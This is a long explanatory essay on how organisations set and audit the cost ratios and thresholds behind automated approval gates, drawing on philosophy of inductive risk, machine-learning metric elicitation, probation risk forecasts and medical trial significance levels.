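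A gate's developers make similar choices when they label past cases. Suppose 20 of a firm's last 1,000 launches clearly did harm and another 20 are doubtful. Counting the doubtful ones as harmful raises the base rate from 2% to 4% and could roughly double the estimated probability of harm for a similar new feature, for example from 1.5% to 3%. With a threshold of 2%, the gate would then stop a feature it would otherwise have approved, even though R hasn't changed.

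### Jeffrey's reply

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agrees that the evidence needed for an action depends on how bad a mistake would be, but concludes that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses rather than accept or reject them.

Jeffrey's main example is the hypothesis that a batch of polio vaccine is free of active virus. The hypothesis doesn't specify how the vaccine will be used. A doctor might give it to children and a vet might give it to pet monkeys, and a probability high enough for the monkeys might be too low for the children. A scientist who accepts or rejects the hypothesis once and for all may apply the wrong standard for at least one of them. The scientist can instead report a probability, which the doctor and the vet can each weigh against the consequences of a mistake in their own case. The problem is worse for a scientific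 law, which bears on so many decisions that wrongly accepting it has no single set of consequences.

This division of labour keeps experts from imposing their values on the people who use their results, and it lets a single estimate serve many decisions. Meta uses its code-risk score in much this way, applying different blocking limits to the same scores at different times.

The loss constants are still a value judgment under Jeffrey's view. Both philosophers think someone has to judge how bad each mistake would be, but they disagree about whether that is part of the scientist's job.

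Rudner anticipated this reply and answered that a scientist who reports a probability of p has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is p. His argument is unconvincing for a single estimate, because a person can be 4% confident of something without accepting a second hypothesis about that figure. It is stronger when applied to the software that produces the estimates. Before a firm relies on an estimator, somebody has to accept that it is accurate enough, and the accuracy required depends on the consequences of error, since a biased estimate does more damage when R is high.

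### Separating the estimate from the threshold in a gate

Jeffrey admits that in industrial quality control the context usually makes clear which action is at stake. The same is true of an automated gate. The hypothesis that a feature is safe is tied to one action, launching it in a particular app, so the loss from a mistake is much more definite than it is for a scientific law. The gate also both estimates the probability that the feature is safe and acts on that estimate, and outsiders see only the verdict unless someone has written down the threshold.

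A firm could restore Jeffrey's division by having the software publish its probability and making a named person responsible for the threshold. That person would set it for a whole class of cases, since looking at every case would be impossible at the scale of Meta's code reviews. People could then dispute the threshold without disputing the estimate.

The separation would be incomplete, because the labels and the choice of estimator would still reflect judgments about which errors matter. The way the software presents its result matters too. Steele argues in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* that scientists who advise policymakers cannot avoid value judgments, partly because of the form in which they must report their results. If a gate reports "low", "medium" or "high" risk instead of a number, whoever drew the lines between the categories has already made part of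 the threshold-setter's decision.

### Error costs in machine learning

The division also fails if the estimate already depends on the losses assigned to errors. *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling* (Karaca, 2021) examines programs that learn from past examples to sort new cases into two classes, such as low-risk and high-risk borrowers. During training, the program adjusts its internal settings to minimise its total loss on the examples. If the two kinds of error are assigned different losses, the best settings depend on the ratio between them. Different ratios can therefore produce different models from the same data, and no one can tell from the data alone which ratio is right.

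In Karaca's example, a bank that values financial security over risk-taking assigns a higher cost to lending to a high-risk customer than to refusing a low-risk one. A bank with the opposite priorities reverses the costs and gets a different model. In cancer screening, the modeller assigns a much higher cost to a missed case than to a false alarm, to protect patients. Karaca concludes that modellers make social value judgments while they build a model, contrary to Jeffrey's division. Karaca keeps part of that division by treating the measurement of how well a finished model fits the test data as a factual matter, but holds that judging whether the fit is good enough for the intended use again involves values.

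The lending model in this example only accepts or refuses. A model that outputs accurate probabilities can leave the loss constants out of training, and someone else can apply them afterwards by setting the threshold. If a modeller instead counts each unsafe example fifty times in training, a score of 50% corresponds to a real risk of only about 2%. If someone then mistook the score for a probability and applied the 2% threshold for R = 50, they would apply the loss ratio twice, and the gate would stop everything with a real risk above about 0.04%. A published probability is therefore useful only if readers know which loss constants, if any, were used in training.

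Some philosophers make the broader claim that values are involved throughout machine learning. Gabbrielle Johnson and Ravit Dotan start from underdetermination, the fact that any finite set of data fits many different models. Developers therefore have to add assumptions to select a model, and Johnson and Dotan argue that social or ethical values enter through these assumptions. Sterkenburg, in *Values in Machine Learning*, a draft from December 2025, finds such arguments "too quick" because developers can have good factual reasons for their assumptions. For example, the designers of an early program for reading handwritten digits built it to look for the same small shapes all over the image because they knew that a shape useful in one place was likely to be useful elsewhere.

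Sterkenburg nevertheless supports the conclusion that such programs depend on more than facts. The designers of the digit reader also made choices for practical reasons, such as using a measure of error that suited their training method. Sterkenburg's criticism does not apply to Karaca's point about error costs, because it leaves aside the argument from inductive risk, which Sterkenburg says philosophers generally consider the strongest of its kind. For anyone examining a gate, the criticism does suggest that knowing how often features cause harm cannot by itself justify a cost ratio, even though knowledge of images can justify a program's design.

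### Base rates and cutoff scores

A firm that has settled its values may still not know where to set its cutoff. Many tests produce a score, such as the concentration of a substance in the blood, rather than a probability. Signal detection theory is a method for choosing a cutoff on such a score when the two groups being distinguished have overlapping scores. Kaivanto and Steel use it to show that the best cutoff depends on the base rate as well as on how bad each kind of error is, and they say philosophers writing about inductive risk have largely neglected this.

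Kaivanto and Steel's main example is a test for tuberculosis. They take a cost ratio of 400 from a 1971 study, which treats missing a case as 400 times as bad as a false alarm. The ratio came from asking a physician about the value of a correct diagnosis to the patient and to society, but also to the physician's own self-esteem, reputation and fees. They then apply this ratio to three populations, assuming a fairly weak test.

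| Population | Share with tuberculosis | Healthy people who test positive | Sick people who test positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.05% | 2% | 14% |
| Romania | 0.12% | 10% | 40% |
| Lusaka province, Zambia | 0.87% | 78% | 96% |

The same values lead to a strict cutoff in the United States and a very loose one in Zambia. This is consistent with the threshold formula, which gives about 0.25% in all three places when R = 400. An American starts with a probability of 0.05%, so the test must raise the odds fivefold to count as positive. Someone in Lusaka province starts at 0.87%, already above the threshold, and tests negative only if the score cuts the odds by a factor of about 3.5. The cost ratio fixes the probability at which to act, and the base rate determines which score corresponds to it. Kaivanto and Steel keep the ratio at 400 everywhere to isolate the effect of the base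 rate, although the real costs probably differ between countries.

A firm that moves a cutoff score from one product to another with a different base rate changes its effective cost ratio, even if nobody's values have changed. So a strict or lenient cutoff is weak evidence of anyone's values until the base rate is known.

### The factual and evaluative parts of a constant

A loss constant combines an estimate of how much harm a mistake would do with a judgment of how much that harm matters. For example, the firm might have set the cost of wrongly approving the friend-suggestion feature at $500,000 because it expects an unsafe version to bring 50 teenagers into contact with predatory strangers before anyone withdraws it, and it values preventing each contact at $10,000. Records of earlier incidents could show that the estimate of 50 is wrong, but they could not refute the $10,000 figure, which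 is a value judgment.

Doubling either figure raises C_FA to $1 million and R from 50 to 100. Two people who disagree about R may therefore disagree about the facts, about values or about both, and R alone does not show which. If the firm records the two figures separately, it can send disagreements about facts to people with data and disagreements about values to whoever has the authority to decide.

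Choosing which harms to count is also a value judgment, and it can matter more than the amount assigned to any of them. For lead-poisoning tests, Kaivanto and Steel report these cost estimates from a 1991 study, in US dollars per person. The indirect costs are losses of "human capital", roughly the value of a person's capacity to work and earn.

| Result | Direct medical cost | Indirect cost | Total |
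|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning found | 1,463 | 2,898 | 4,361 |
| Poisoning missed | 63 | 6,096 | 6,159 |
| Healthy person cleared | 63 | 0 | 63 |
| Healthy person misdiagnosed | 168 | 0 | 168 |

When all the costs are totaled, missing a case costs $1,798 more than finding it, and a false alarm costs $105 more than a correct all-clear. The cost ratio is about 17, and the threshold is about 5.5%. If a clinic counted only its direct costs, missing a case would be $1,400 cheaper than finding it, and its cheapest policy would be to diagnose no one. Every dollar figure could be accurate in both calculations. Even the totals leave out suffering that does not reduce a person's earning capacity.

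A firm that sets its loss constants to protect its own finances has made a value judgment by choosing that aim. Given the aim, the constants are forecasts of fines, refunds and lost revenue, and the firm might call them plain accounting. Dressel makes a related point about science, arguing that once people have fixed the general aim, working out how well a choice serves it is a matter of means and not a new value judgment.

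In practice, the two parts are hard to separate. An analyst who fears the consequences of understating a harm may choose a cautious estimate, which brings a value judgment into the factual part. Giving a range with probabilities instead of one cautious figure reduces this problem. Sterkenburg similarly argues that factual and practical reasons mix in algorithm design, but that it still helps to distinguish them.

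### Setting all errors equal

Some teams may try to stay neutral by giving every error the same cost. This sets R at 1 and the threshold at 50%, so the gate would approve a feature with a 49% chance of exposing teenagers to predatory strangers. Karaca notes that machine-learning researchers call training with equal costs "cost-insensitive", and that it aims to maximise accuracy. Despite its name, the method still assigns costs to errors, and it makes them equal. Sterkenburg points out that facts alone don't force this choice either.

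Suppose the team compares two gates on 1,000 features, of which 30 are unsafe. Gate A makes 5 false approvals and 60 false holds, and gate B makes 25 false approvals and 10 false holds. If the team weights both errors equally, it chooses B, which makes 35 errors to A's 65. But B approves 25 of the 30 unsafe features, and anyone who thinks a false approval is more than 2.5 times as bad as a false hold should prefer A.

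There is also no single way to treat errors equally. Suppose a false approval harms 50 teenagers, a false hold makes 100,000 users wait six weeks for the feature, and the dollar costs are unchanged.

| What the team counts equally | R | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Each wrong decision | 1 | 50% |
| Each person affected | 0.0005 | 99.95% |
| Each dollar of estimated loss | 50 | 2% |

All three rules treat something equally, but their thresholds range from 2% to almost 100%. To choose between them, the team has to answer the question it hoped to avoid, whether a teenager's contact with a predator matters as much as a user's six-week wait. Not knowing the right ratio, R, is also no reason to set it to 1. If the team's experts put R between 10 and 100, none of them considers 1 plausible.

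R = 1 can still be the right choice. If a gate sorts bug reports between two teams, and a report sent to the wrong team wastes about an hour in either direction, R = 1 can be defended on the grounds that both errors waste about the same amount of time. A team that has no such reason and does not want to choose a ratio can publish how many errors of each kind the gate makes at several thresholds, and leave the choice to someone with the authority to make it.

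## How organisations obtain the numbers

An organisation can work out a cost ratio by adding up the losses from past mistakes. It can also use elicitation, which means obtaining people's loss constants by asking questions or offering choices. It can ask people for a ratio, ask them how probable harm must be before they would stop approving, or infer the ratio from their choices between classifiers, which are programs that sort cases into classes, as a gate does.

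There is little evidence about whom firms ask. No AI developer appears to have published an account of eliciting an approval gate's loss constants from its staff. Meta lets individual organisations adjust RADAR's thresholds, but a team can pick a threshold without considering how bad an error would be. *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons* (Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues, 2019) notes that companies routinely hire statisticians and economists to monitor performance metrics. *Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and Its Applications* (Hiranandani, 2021) proposes asking doctors about medical software and groups of ethicists about fairness. The fullest accounts of real elicitation come from outside AI safety, where researchers questioned patients with heart failure and the heads of a probation department.

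### Adding up past costs

Past costs are a good guide when an organisation's accounts record the cost of both kinds of mistake. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (Kang and Mussmann, 2026) explains that in fraud detection, missing a fraudulent payment costs the amount of the payment, and a false alarm costs a fixed sum for the investigation. In content moderation, by contrast, accounts do not record the cost of misjudging a borderline comment.

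Most approval gates fall somewhere between the two. After a false approval, a firm's records may show engineers' hours, refunds and fines, but not harm that nobody reported or that someone else paid for. Records also tend to miss rare disasters. Suppose a typical false approval costs $400,000, but one in 500 costs $500 million. The true average is about $1.4 million. A firm with 100 past false approvals has an 82% chance of never having seen a disaster, and the average in its records would then be $400,000. If a false hold costs $10,000, the firm would set R at 40 instead of 140.

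False holds leave even less evidence. Firms don't file an incident report when a harmless feature waits six weeks, and if a feature never launches, they don't find out whether it was safe. A firm could learn part of C_FA but almost nothing about C_FH from its records alone.

When there is no ledger, Kang and Mussmann propose inferring the loss for each mistake from how far human labellers agreed. If ten people all call a comment toxic, misclassifying it is a clear failure, but if they split six to four, either answer is defensible. Their formula assigns about seven times as much loss to a mistake on the first comment as to one on the second. On a large set of online comments, one model misclassified 5.3% of comments but incurred only 1.8% of the possible loss, because most of its mistakes were on comments the labellers disagreed about.

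This method measures how clear a case is, not how much harm a mistake does. If the votes are unanimous, it assigns the same loss to misjudging a mild insult as to misjudging a death threat. It also assigns the same loss to removing a comment that all ten people consider harmless as to leaving up one that all ten consider toxic. An organisation can therefore use the votes to rank mistakes by how obvious they are, but not to obtain R.

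### Asking for a ratio or a break-even probability

An organisation can ask directly how many needless delays would be as bad as one harmful launch. This is quick, and the Philadelphia officials described below could answer when pressed. But Hiranandani and colleagues warn that people are often inaccurate when asked for absolute judgments of this kind. An answer of 50 also leaves unclear how much of it is a factual estimate and how much is a value judgment.

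With the break-even question, the organisation instead asks a person how likely harm would have to be for them to be equally willing to approve the feature and to hold it. The answer is the person's threshold, p*, and solving the threshold formula for R gives R = (1 − p*) / p*.

This question suits people who think in terms of risk, but at the low probabilities relevant to a safety gate, small differences in the answer change R a great deal. Someone with no real feel for the difference between 1% and 2% cannot say whether R is 99 or 49.

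The wording also has to specify what happens to a feature the gate does not approve. Suppose an expert's true losses are $500,000 for a false approval and $10,000 for a false hold, so R is 50. If the expert assumes that an unapproved feature goes to a reviewer for $5,000, their break-even probability will be $5,000 / $500,000, or 1%. An analyst who thought the expert was choosing between approving and holding would infer an R of 99, about twice the true value.

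An organisation can ask a manager how much worse a harmful launch is than a delay, and also what risk of harm would make them hold a launch, then compare the answers. If the manager says a harmful launch is ten times as bad as a delay but would hold any launch with more than a 1% risk of harm, the two answers imply ratios of 10 and 99, and the manager needs to revise at least one of them. There seems to be no published test of which question works better with people who run approval gates.

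### Choosing between classifiers

In metric elicitation, researchers show a person the confusion matrices of two classifiers and ask which one the person prefers. A confusion matrix is a table that counts the correct and incorrect decisions of each kind. After a series of such choices, an algorithm works out which cost ratio would explain them, so the person never has to state a number.

Hiranandani and colleagues designed the method around a doctor who has some sense of how bad a missed cancer is compared with a false alarm but cannot put a figure on it. They assume that the doctor cares only about the numbers in the matrix and that each further error of a given kind is as bad as the last. A preference of this kind has one best threshold. As the threshold moves towards it from either side, the doctor likes the results more and more. The algorithm therefore only has to search for the peak:

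1. Start with the range of possible thresholds, from 0% to 100%, and mark five evenly spaced points, including the two ends.
2. Show the person the confusion matrices for each neighbouring pair of points, which makes four comparisons, and record which matrix they prefer each time.
3. Keep the half of the range that must contain the peak.
4. Repeat until the range is narrow enough, then take its midpoint as the person's threshold and convert it into a cost ratio.

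One series of choices that leads to a threshold of 12.5% runs as follows. The person sees only the matrices, never the thresholds.

| Round | Thresholds behind the matrices | Favourite | Range that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 100% | 25% | 0% to 50% |
| 2 | 0%, 12.5%, 25%, 37.5%, 50% | 12.5% | 0% to 25% |
| 3 | 0%, 6.3%, 12.5%, 18.8%, 25% | 12.5% | 6.3% to 18.8% |
| 4 | 6.3%, 9.4%, 12.5%, 15.6%, 18.8% | 12.5% | 9.4% to 15.6% |
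| 5 | 9.4%, 10.9%, 12.5%, 14.1%, 15.6% | 12.5% | 10.9% to 14.1% |

A classifier with this threshold reports cancer whenever the probability of cancer is at least 12.5%, so the person treats a missed cancer as seven times as bad as a false alarm. Each halving of the range takes four more comparisons, and Hiranandani and colleagues prove that no method can make the number of comparisons grow at a slower rate.

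#### The first user study

The original paper did not test the method on people. *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice* (Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022) tested it on ten subjects aged 25 to 28. Half had no knowledge of machine learning, and none reported more than some knowledge of healthcare. The subjects chose between systems for diagnosing breast cancer. Ali and colleagues built the systems from a public dataset of 699 samples, using half to train a model and the other half to produce the confusion matrices.

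The subjects first learned to read the matrices, which a web page displayed as flow charts and bar charts with figures out of 100 patients. They then made the comparisons for the search, which stopped once the range was narrower than five percentage points. The page then showed fifteen randomly chosen pairs as a check, without announcing a change. Ali and colleagues counted how often each subject's choices on these pairs matched those the elicited ratio predicted.

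| Subjects | Elicited threshold | Cost of a missed cancer, in false alarms | Agreement on the check questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.1% | 31 | 87%, 100% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 7 | 87%, 93%, 93% |
| 3 | 14.1% | 6.1 | 87%, 100%, 100% |
| 1 | 32.8% | 2.0 | 73% |
| 1 | 35.9% | 1.8 | 87% |

In interviews afterwards, every subject said that missing cancers was worse than raising false alarms, but none could say with full confidence how many times worse. They agreed that comparing two matrices was easier than naming a ratio. Ali and colleagues take this as further evidence that the method is effective. It is also consistent with the subjects having had no settled ratio in mind, because the algorithm produces a ratio for anyone who answers its questions.

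Ali and colleagues had no baseline for their agreement scores, so they could not say how good a score of 87% is. If one matrix in a random pair is much better than the other, many different ratios predict the same choice. The check questions also take the same form as the search questions, so they test whether a subject is consistent, not whether the subject would endorse the ratio as a rule for treating patients.

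The method is also least precise at low thresholds, where precision matters most for a safety gate. The final range for the two subjects at 3.1% ran from about 1.6% to 4.7%, so even with perfect answers their ratio could be anywhere from 20 to 63. For the subject at 35.9%, a range of the same width gives ratios between 1.7 and 1.9. Narrowing the range to a tenth of a percentage point would take ten rounds, or 40 comparisons, instead of five rounds and 20. It would also take much more data, because with only about 350 patients in the test half, thresholds close together can produce identical matrices, which leaves the subject nothing to choose between.

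Later work has mostly developed the algorithms. *Cost and Reward Infused Metric Elicitation* (Bhateja, Hashmi and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to things a user may care about that a confusion matrix omits, such as a model's price and speed. The method was tested on synthetic data with simulated users, who answered 120 questions in the simplest case, more than most busy managers would answer. No larger study with human subjects appears to have followed the one by Ali and colleagues, and nobody seems to have tried the method on people who approve AI systems.

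### The Philadelphia probation forecasts

In 2005 Philadelphia's Adult Probation and Parole Department asked the University of Pennsylvania to forecast which people under its supervision would commit murder. The department supervised about 50,000 people, and a typical officer was responsible for 150 to 200. It planned a special unit with caseloads under 20 to offer services such as therapy and job training to those with the highest forecast risk. Berk, Sherman and colleagues (2009) describe how they obtained a cost ratio for the forecasts in *Forecasting murder within a population of probationers and parolees*.

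In several conversations with the researchers, department officials said they considered it a very serious error to miss someone who went on to commit or attempt murder. False alarms troubled them much less, because these mainly meant spending on extra services that might be worth providing anyway. When the researchers pressed for a number, the officials broadly agreed that a miss was about ten times as bad as a false alarm. The researchers also tried ratios from 7 to 12, and the results changed too little for anyone to object. The Bureau of Justice Assistance, a US government agency, gives the same rationale, that a death is worse than supervising someone more closely than necessary.

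In the 30,000 past cases used to build the model, 322 people were charged with murder or attempted murder within two years. The model identified 137 of them, missed 185 and raised 1,764 false alarms. Berk and colleagues had adjusted it by trial and error until false alarms outnumbered misses by roughly ten to one. The final ratio was 9.5 to one, which they regarded as very close to the officials' ratio.

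But 9.5 is a ratio of errors, and the officials had stated a ratio of costs. DeKay showed that people often confuse the two. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the model's 1,764 false alarms and 185 misses were together as bad as 3,614 false alarms. Flagging nobody would have missed all 322 people, which is as bad as 3,220 false alarms, so by the officials' own ratio the department would have done better without the model.

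The forecasts were worth using only for someone who thought a miss was at least 13 times as bad as a false alarm. The threshold would be even higher if intensive supervision failed to prevent some of the murders it was aimed at, and Berk and colleagues left open whether it would prevent them all. The officials may well have thought a miss was that much worse, since false alarms worried them little, but they gave a different number.

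#### From ten to 2.6

The department later widened the forecasts to cover any serious offence, defined as murder, attempted murder, aggravated assault, robbery or a sexual crime. Barnes and Hyatt (2012) report in *Classifying Adult Probationers by Forecasting Future Offending* that an early model with the leadership's initial ratio of ten put far more people in the high-risk group than the department could manage. After weeks of studying caseloads and staffing, its leaders had concluded that the group could hold at most about 15% of cases.

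After several more attempts, the department settled on a lower ratio. The version it introduced in November 2011 flagged 15.7% of past cases as high-risk, with 11,700 false alarms and 4,468 misses. Barnes and Hyatt divide the false alarms by the misses and call the result, 2.6, the cost ratio. This is again a ratio of errors, so it does not show how much worse the leaders thought a miss was than a false alarm.

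The change was a response to caseloads, and nothing in the account suggests that the leaders had come to think violent crime less serious. A shortage of officers is a legitimate reason to flag fewer people, because each false alarm then takes close supervision away from someone else. But a department, or a firm with too few reviewers, should record its capacity limit separately from its judgment of harm. Otherwise a successor may mistake 2.6 for a judgment of how serious violent crime is and keep it after more staff arrive.

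Capacity also influenced what the department counted as harm. According to Barnes and Hyatt, forecasting over five years instead of two would have pushed the number of actual serious offenders above the 15% limit. The model would then have had to make more misses than false alarms, which the leaders considered unacceptable. Adding burglary or simple assault to the definition would have caused similar problems.

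An elicited ratio also applies only to the decision for which people gave it. Philadelphia judges asked to see the murder forecasts when setting bail. For the special unit, a false alarm meant extra attention and services, but in a bail hearing it could keep someone in jail. The officials' ten-to-one ratio is therefore of little use for bail decisions.

### Patients' preferences in medical approval

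Regulators face a similar choice when they decide how strong the results of a clinical trial must be. By convention, a treatment passes if a result as good as the one observed would occur at most 2.5% of the time if the treatment had no benefit. This limit, the significance level, is the rate at which useless treatments pass. Raising it lets more useless treatments through but rejects fewer useful ones. Andrew Lo of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and colleagues argue that the limit should depend on how bad each mistake is for patients.

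Their work on drugs takes the losses from public-health statistics, not from patients' answers. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, a paper on the US Food and Drug Administration, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) used data on the burden of 25 of the most lethal diseases. They calculated a best limit of 27.9% for pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and had no existing therapies, and 1.2% for prostate cancer, which is less deadly. A commentary published by The BMJ called a related proposal to relax the standard for metastatic pancreatic cancer a bad idea, and noted that patients would expose themselves to therapies with unproven benefits.

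Work on medical devices uses patients' stated preferences. *Patient-Centered Clinical Trial Design for Heart Failure Devices via Bayesian Decision Analysis* (Chaudhuri, Adamson and colleagues, 2023) draws on a survey in which people with heart failure chose between hypothetical devices with different benefits and risks. From these choices, statisticians estimated how much patients valued an extra year of life and how much they disliked complications or a higher risk of death, so patients did not have to state a ratio of losses themselves.

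Chaudhuri and colleagues then imagined a device that, if it works, gives patients an extra year of life with marked limits on physical activity. Whether or not it works, it raises the risk of death within 30 days by half a percentage point and the risk of complications by ten points. The expected loss from a trial of this device is

p₀·α·L₁ + p₁·β·L₂

where p₀ and p₁ are the prior probabilities that the device is useless or useful, α is the chance that a useless device passes, and β is the chance that a useful one fails. L₁ and L₂ are the losses to each patient from wrongly approving and wrongly rejecting it, so L₁/L₂ is the cost ratio R. The survey put this ratio at 3.52. With even prior odds and 600 patients in each half of the trial, the loss is smallest when α is 3.2%, slightly looser than the conventional 2.5%.

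The 3.2% limit and the threshold formula's result of 1 / (1 + 3.52), or about 22%, differ because they measure different probabilities. The 3.2% is the chance that a useless device passes the trial, and the 22% is the chance that a device that only just passes is useless. An approval gate uses the second kind of probability, so a firm that set its gate's threshold to a significance level would be using the wrong number.

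The ratio also depends heavily on the assumed facts about the device.

| Added risk of complications | Cost ratio | Best significance level |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1.05 | 7.7% |
| 10 points | 3.52 | 3.2% |
| 12.5 points | 10.3 | 1.3% |
| 15 points | none | the device is not worth having |

The ratio varies tenfold across the rows, even though patients' values stay the same and only the assumed harm changes. A survey about values therefore cannot set a loss constant without good estimates of the harm each mistake would cause.

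Patients also differ widely. For a more risk-tolerant group, which included more people who already had a cardiac device, the best limit was 9.4%. For the risk-averse group, the imagined device was not worth having even if it worked, so the method would reject it without a trial. Chaudhuri, Ben Chaouch and colleagues (2025) found a similar divide in Parkinson's disease. The best limits were between 4% and 10% for patients who had already received deep brain stimulation, and between 0.2% and 4.4% for those who had not. Experience may make people less afraid of a device, but people who were already less afraid may also have been more likely to choose one.

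The heart-failure trial was hypothetical, and no regulator adopted the 3.2% limit. However, preference surveys have played a part in a real decision. *Giving Patients a Voice in Regulatory Decisions*, from the US research institute RTI, links an earlier survey about weight-loss devices to a "landmark approval decision". In *Patient-centered clinical trials*, Chaudhuri, Ho and colleagues (2018) later applied the Bayesian method to actual trial data for such devices and found that the best limits could differ substantially from the usual ones. There is no sign that a regulator has yet used this calculation to set its error rate.

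### Framing and self-interest

The same errors can look very different depending on how a questioner presents them. In the earlier comparison of two gates on 1,000 features, 30 of them unsafe, gate A made 5 false approvals and 60 false holds, while gate B made 25 false approvals and 10 false holds. As shares of all features, B's false approvals are 2 percentage points higher than A's and its false holds are 5 points lower, so B may seem the better choice. But B looks reckless when the questioner reports that it approved 83% of the unsafe features and A approved 17%.

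The user study gives some reason to expect a framing effect, though neither Ali and colleagues nor the Philadelphia researchers tested for one directly. Its subjects struggled with questions that ran in the opposite direction to the flow chart, and after a few rounds they tended to ignore the bar charts. They asked for rates as well as counts, and they wanted a description of how each error would affect patients, such as its financial and emotional effects. Without that description, subjects had to guess the effects themselves, so differences in their guesses may explain part of the spread in their ratios. A firm can test for framing by showing people the same pair of gates in both formats and checking whether their choice changes.

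In Philadelphia, the officials' answer changed once they saw how it would affect caseloads. A firm could therefore ask people for a ratio, show them the approvals and holds it would have produced on past cases, and then ask again. The second answer is better informed but may reflect what is convenient, so the firm should keep both.

Self-interest is harder to detect than a framing effect. Managers of product teams have a reason to overstate the cost of delay when their firm judges those teams partly on launch speed, as Meta does. If the manager of the friend-suggestion feature claims that a false hold costs $50,000 instead of $10,000, R falls from 50 to 10. The threshold then rises from 2% to 9%, so the feature, which has a 4% risk, passes.

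Asking people to choose between classifiers does not prevent this. A manager who wants a lenient gate can pick the matrix with fewer false holds every time. Hiranandani and colleagues show that their algorithm tolerates random mistakes in the answers, but that result does not cover a consistent slant. The manager would also do well on check questions like those in the user study, because they test whether answers are consistent, not whether they are honest.

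An official who will be blamed for a visible miss but not for a needless detention has the opposite incentive, to state a high ratio. The Pennsylvania Gazette, the University of Pennsylvania's alumni magazine, describes a parolee who killed four people after officials had underestimated how dangerous he was. It notes that such cases can push decision-makers towards false alarms, which fill prisons with people who pose no threat. A firm's safety reviewers may be in a similar position to these officials.

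The people who write the questions may also have a stake in the answers. Device makers helped fund the heart-failure study, and their researchers helped develop its survey with staff from the FDA and Duke University. Manufacturers generally gain from looser limits. However, not all of the study's results favour them, since the risk-averse patients would have rejected the device.

Firms can reduce the problem by asking for estimates of parts of the ratio that somebody can check later. If a manager predicts that a six-week delay will cost $50,000 in lost revenue, the firm can compare that prediction with its accounts, which it cannot do with a bare statement that "R is 10". It also helps to ask before any particular launch is at stake, and to put the same questions to people who have nothing to gain from the answer.

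### When the answers differ widely

The subjects in the user study gave ratios from 1.8 to 31, which correspond to thresholds from about 36% down to 3%. This wide spread is itself a finding, and an average would hide it. The average also depends on whether ratios or thresholds are averaged. The mean of the ten ratios is about 10.5, but the mean of the ten thresholds corresponds to a ratio of about 5.5.

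Some of the spread may be measurement error. None of these studies reports how much each person's own answers vary, which asking the same people again a week later would show. If one person's answers range from 5 to 20, then one person answering 7 and another 12 is little evidence that they disagree.

Any remaining disagreement may be about facts. The firm can detect this if it asked people separately how much harm they expect and how much that harm matters. Better data can narrow a factual disagreement, and people can then restate their ratios.

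Any remaining difference in values matters only for submissions whose risk lies between the lowest and highest thresholds, here about 3% and 36%. The firm could send these submissions to a reviewer or choose a single threshold by a method such as minimax.

People do not always need to agree. A cautious heart patient can refuse a device that a regulator has approved, so approval mainly affects patients who want the device. A firm could likewise offer a risky feature only to users who opt in. This works only when the people who accept the risk are also the ones who would be harmed. It would not work for the friend-suggestion feature, because an adult who turned it on would be accepting a risk on behalf of everyone in their phone's contacts.

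## Auditing a gate: the cost ratio its decisions imply

People's answers about a cost ratio may be vague or self-serving, and many firms never ask for one. An auditor can still work out a gate's implied cost ratio, the value of R that would make its observed decisions the best ones. Computer scientists call this kind of problem inverse decision theory. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) formalizes it by assuming that a decision-maker chose the rule with the lowest expected loss, then finding the loss parameter that makes this true.

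### Recovering the ratio

If a gate approves submissions up to a known probability of harm p*, the threshold formula gives the implied cost ratio R = (1 − p*) / p*. For a gate that approves submissions with up to a 2% probability of harm, the ratio is 49. When the cutoff is a rank or a raw score, the auditor has to compare the gate's errors with those it would have made at other settings the firm could have chosen.

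In the earlier comparison, for example, gate A made 20 fewer false approvals than gate B but 50 more false holds, so a firm that chose A acted as if R were at least 2.5.

The same comparison works with error rates if the auditor knows the base rate, π. Let m be the miss rate, the share of unsafe submissions that the gate approves, and f the share of safe submissions that it holds. The average loss per submission is

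π·m·C_FA + (1 − π)·f·C_FH

A firm that prefers a lenient gate to a strict one therefore acts as if

R ≤ (1 − π)/π × (f_strict − f_lenient) / (m_lenient − m_strict)

The first factor is the number of safe submissions for each unsafe one. The second is how many percentage points the lenient gate lowers the false-hold rate for each point it adds to the miss rate. A firm that prefers the strict gate acts as if R were at least the product of the two.

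When a gate has only a few settings to compare, its decisions imply a range for R rather than a single value. For example, suppose that 1 in 1,000 code changes at Meta causes a severe fault. Based on the share of faults that each of Meta's limits on risky changes would have caught in its tests, blocking nothing is best if R is below about 360, blocking the riskiest 10% is best if R is between 360 and 700, and blocking the riskiest 50% is best if R is higher. Under that assumption, Meta's implied ratio rises from under 360 on an ordinary day to over 700 around Black Friday.

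If the cutoff can move continuously, the auditor can compare the current setting with slightly stricter and looser ones, which narrows the range of implied cost ratios to a single value. This value corresponds to the slope, at the current setting, of the gate's ROC curve, which plots the share of unsafe cases caught against the share of safe cases wrongly flagged. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) gives the equivalent rule for medical tests.

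A gate that can escalate has two thresholds, and the auditor needs both to calculate the cost ratio R. If reviewers are always right, R equals one minus the upper threshold, divided by the lower one. For a gate that escalates between 1% and 50%, R is 0.5 / 0.01, or 50. Using the lower threshold alone would give 99.

Even a precise implied ratio gives no dollar amounts, and it does not distinguish between the harm a firm expects and the value the firm places on preventing that harm.

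### Three assumptions behind the calculation

The calculation from a stated threshold assumes accurate probabilities. If submissions that score 2% do harm 4% of the time, a 2% threshold implies an R of 24, not 49. An update to the scoring model can introduce such an error even if the threshold stays the same. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) tests for this by keeping the threshold from before a round of training on feedback and comparing the model's later decisions with those based on the true probabilities. An error changes a decision only if it moves the probability across the threshold, so the average error is a poor guide to the loss. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, note that a model can support the best decisions if its probabilities fall on the correct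 side of the threshold, even if they are otherwise inaccurate. The auditor should therefore check accuracy near the threshold and repeat the check after every update.

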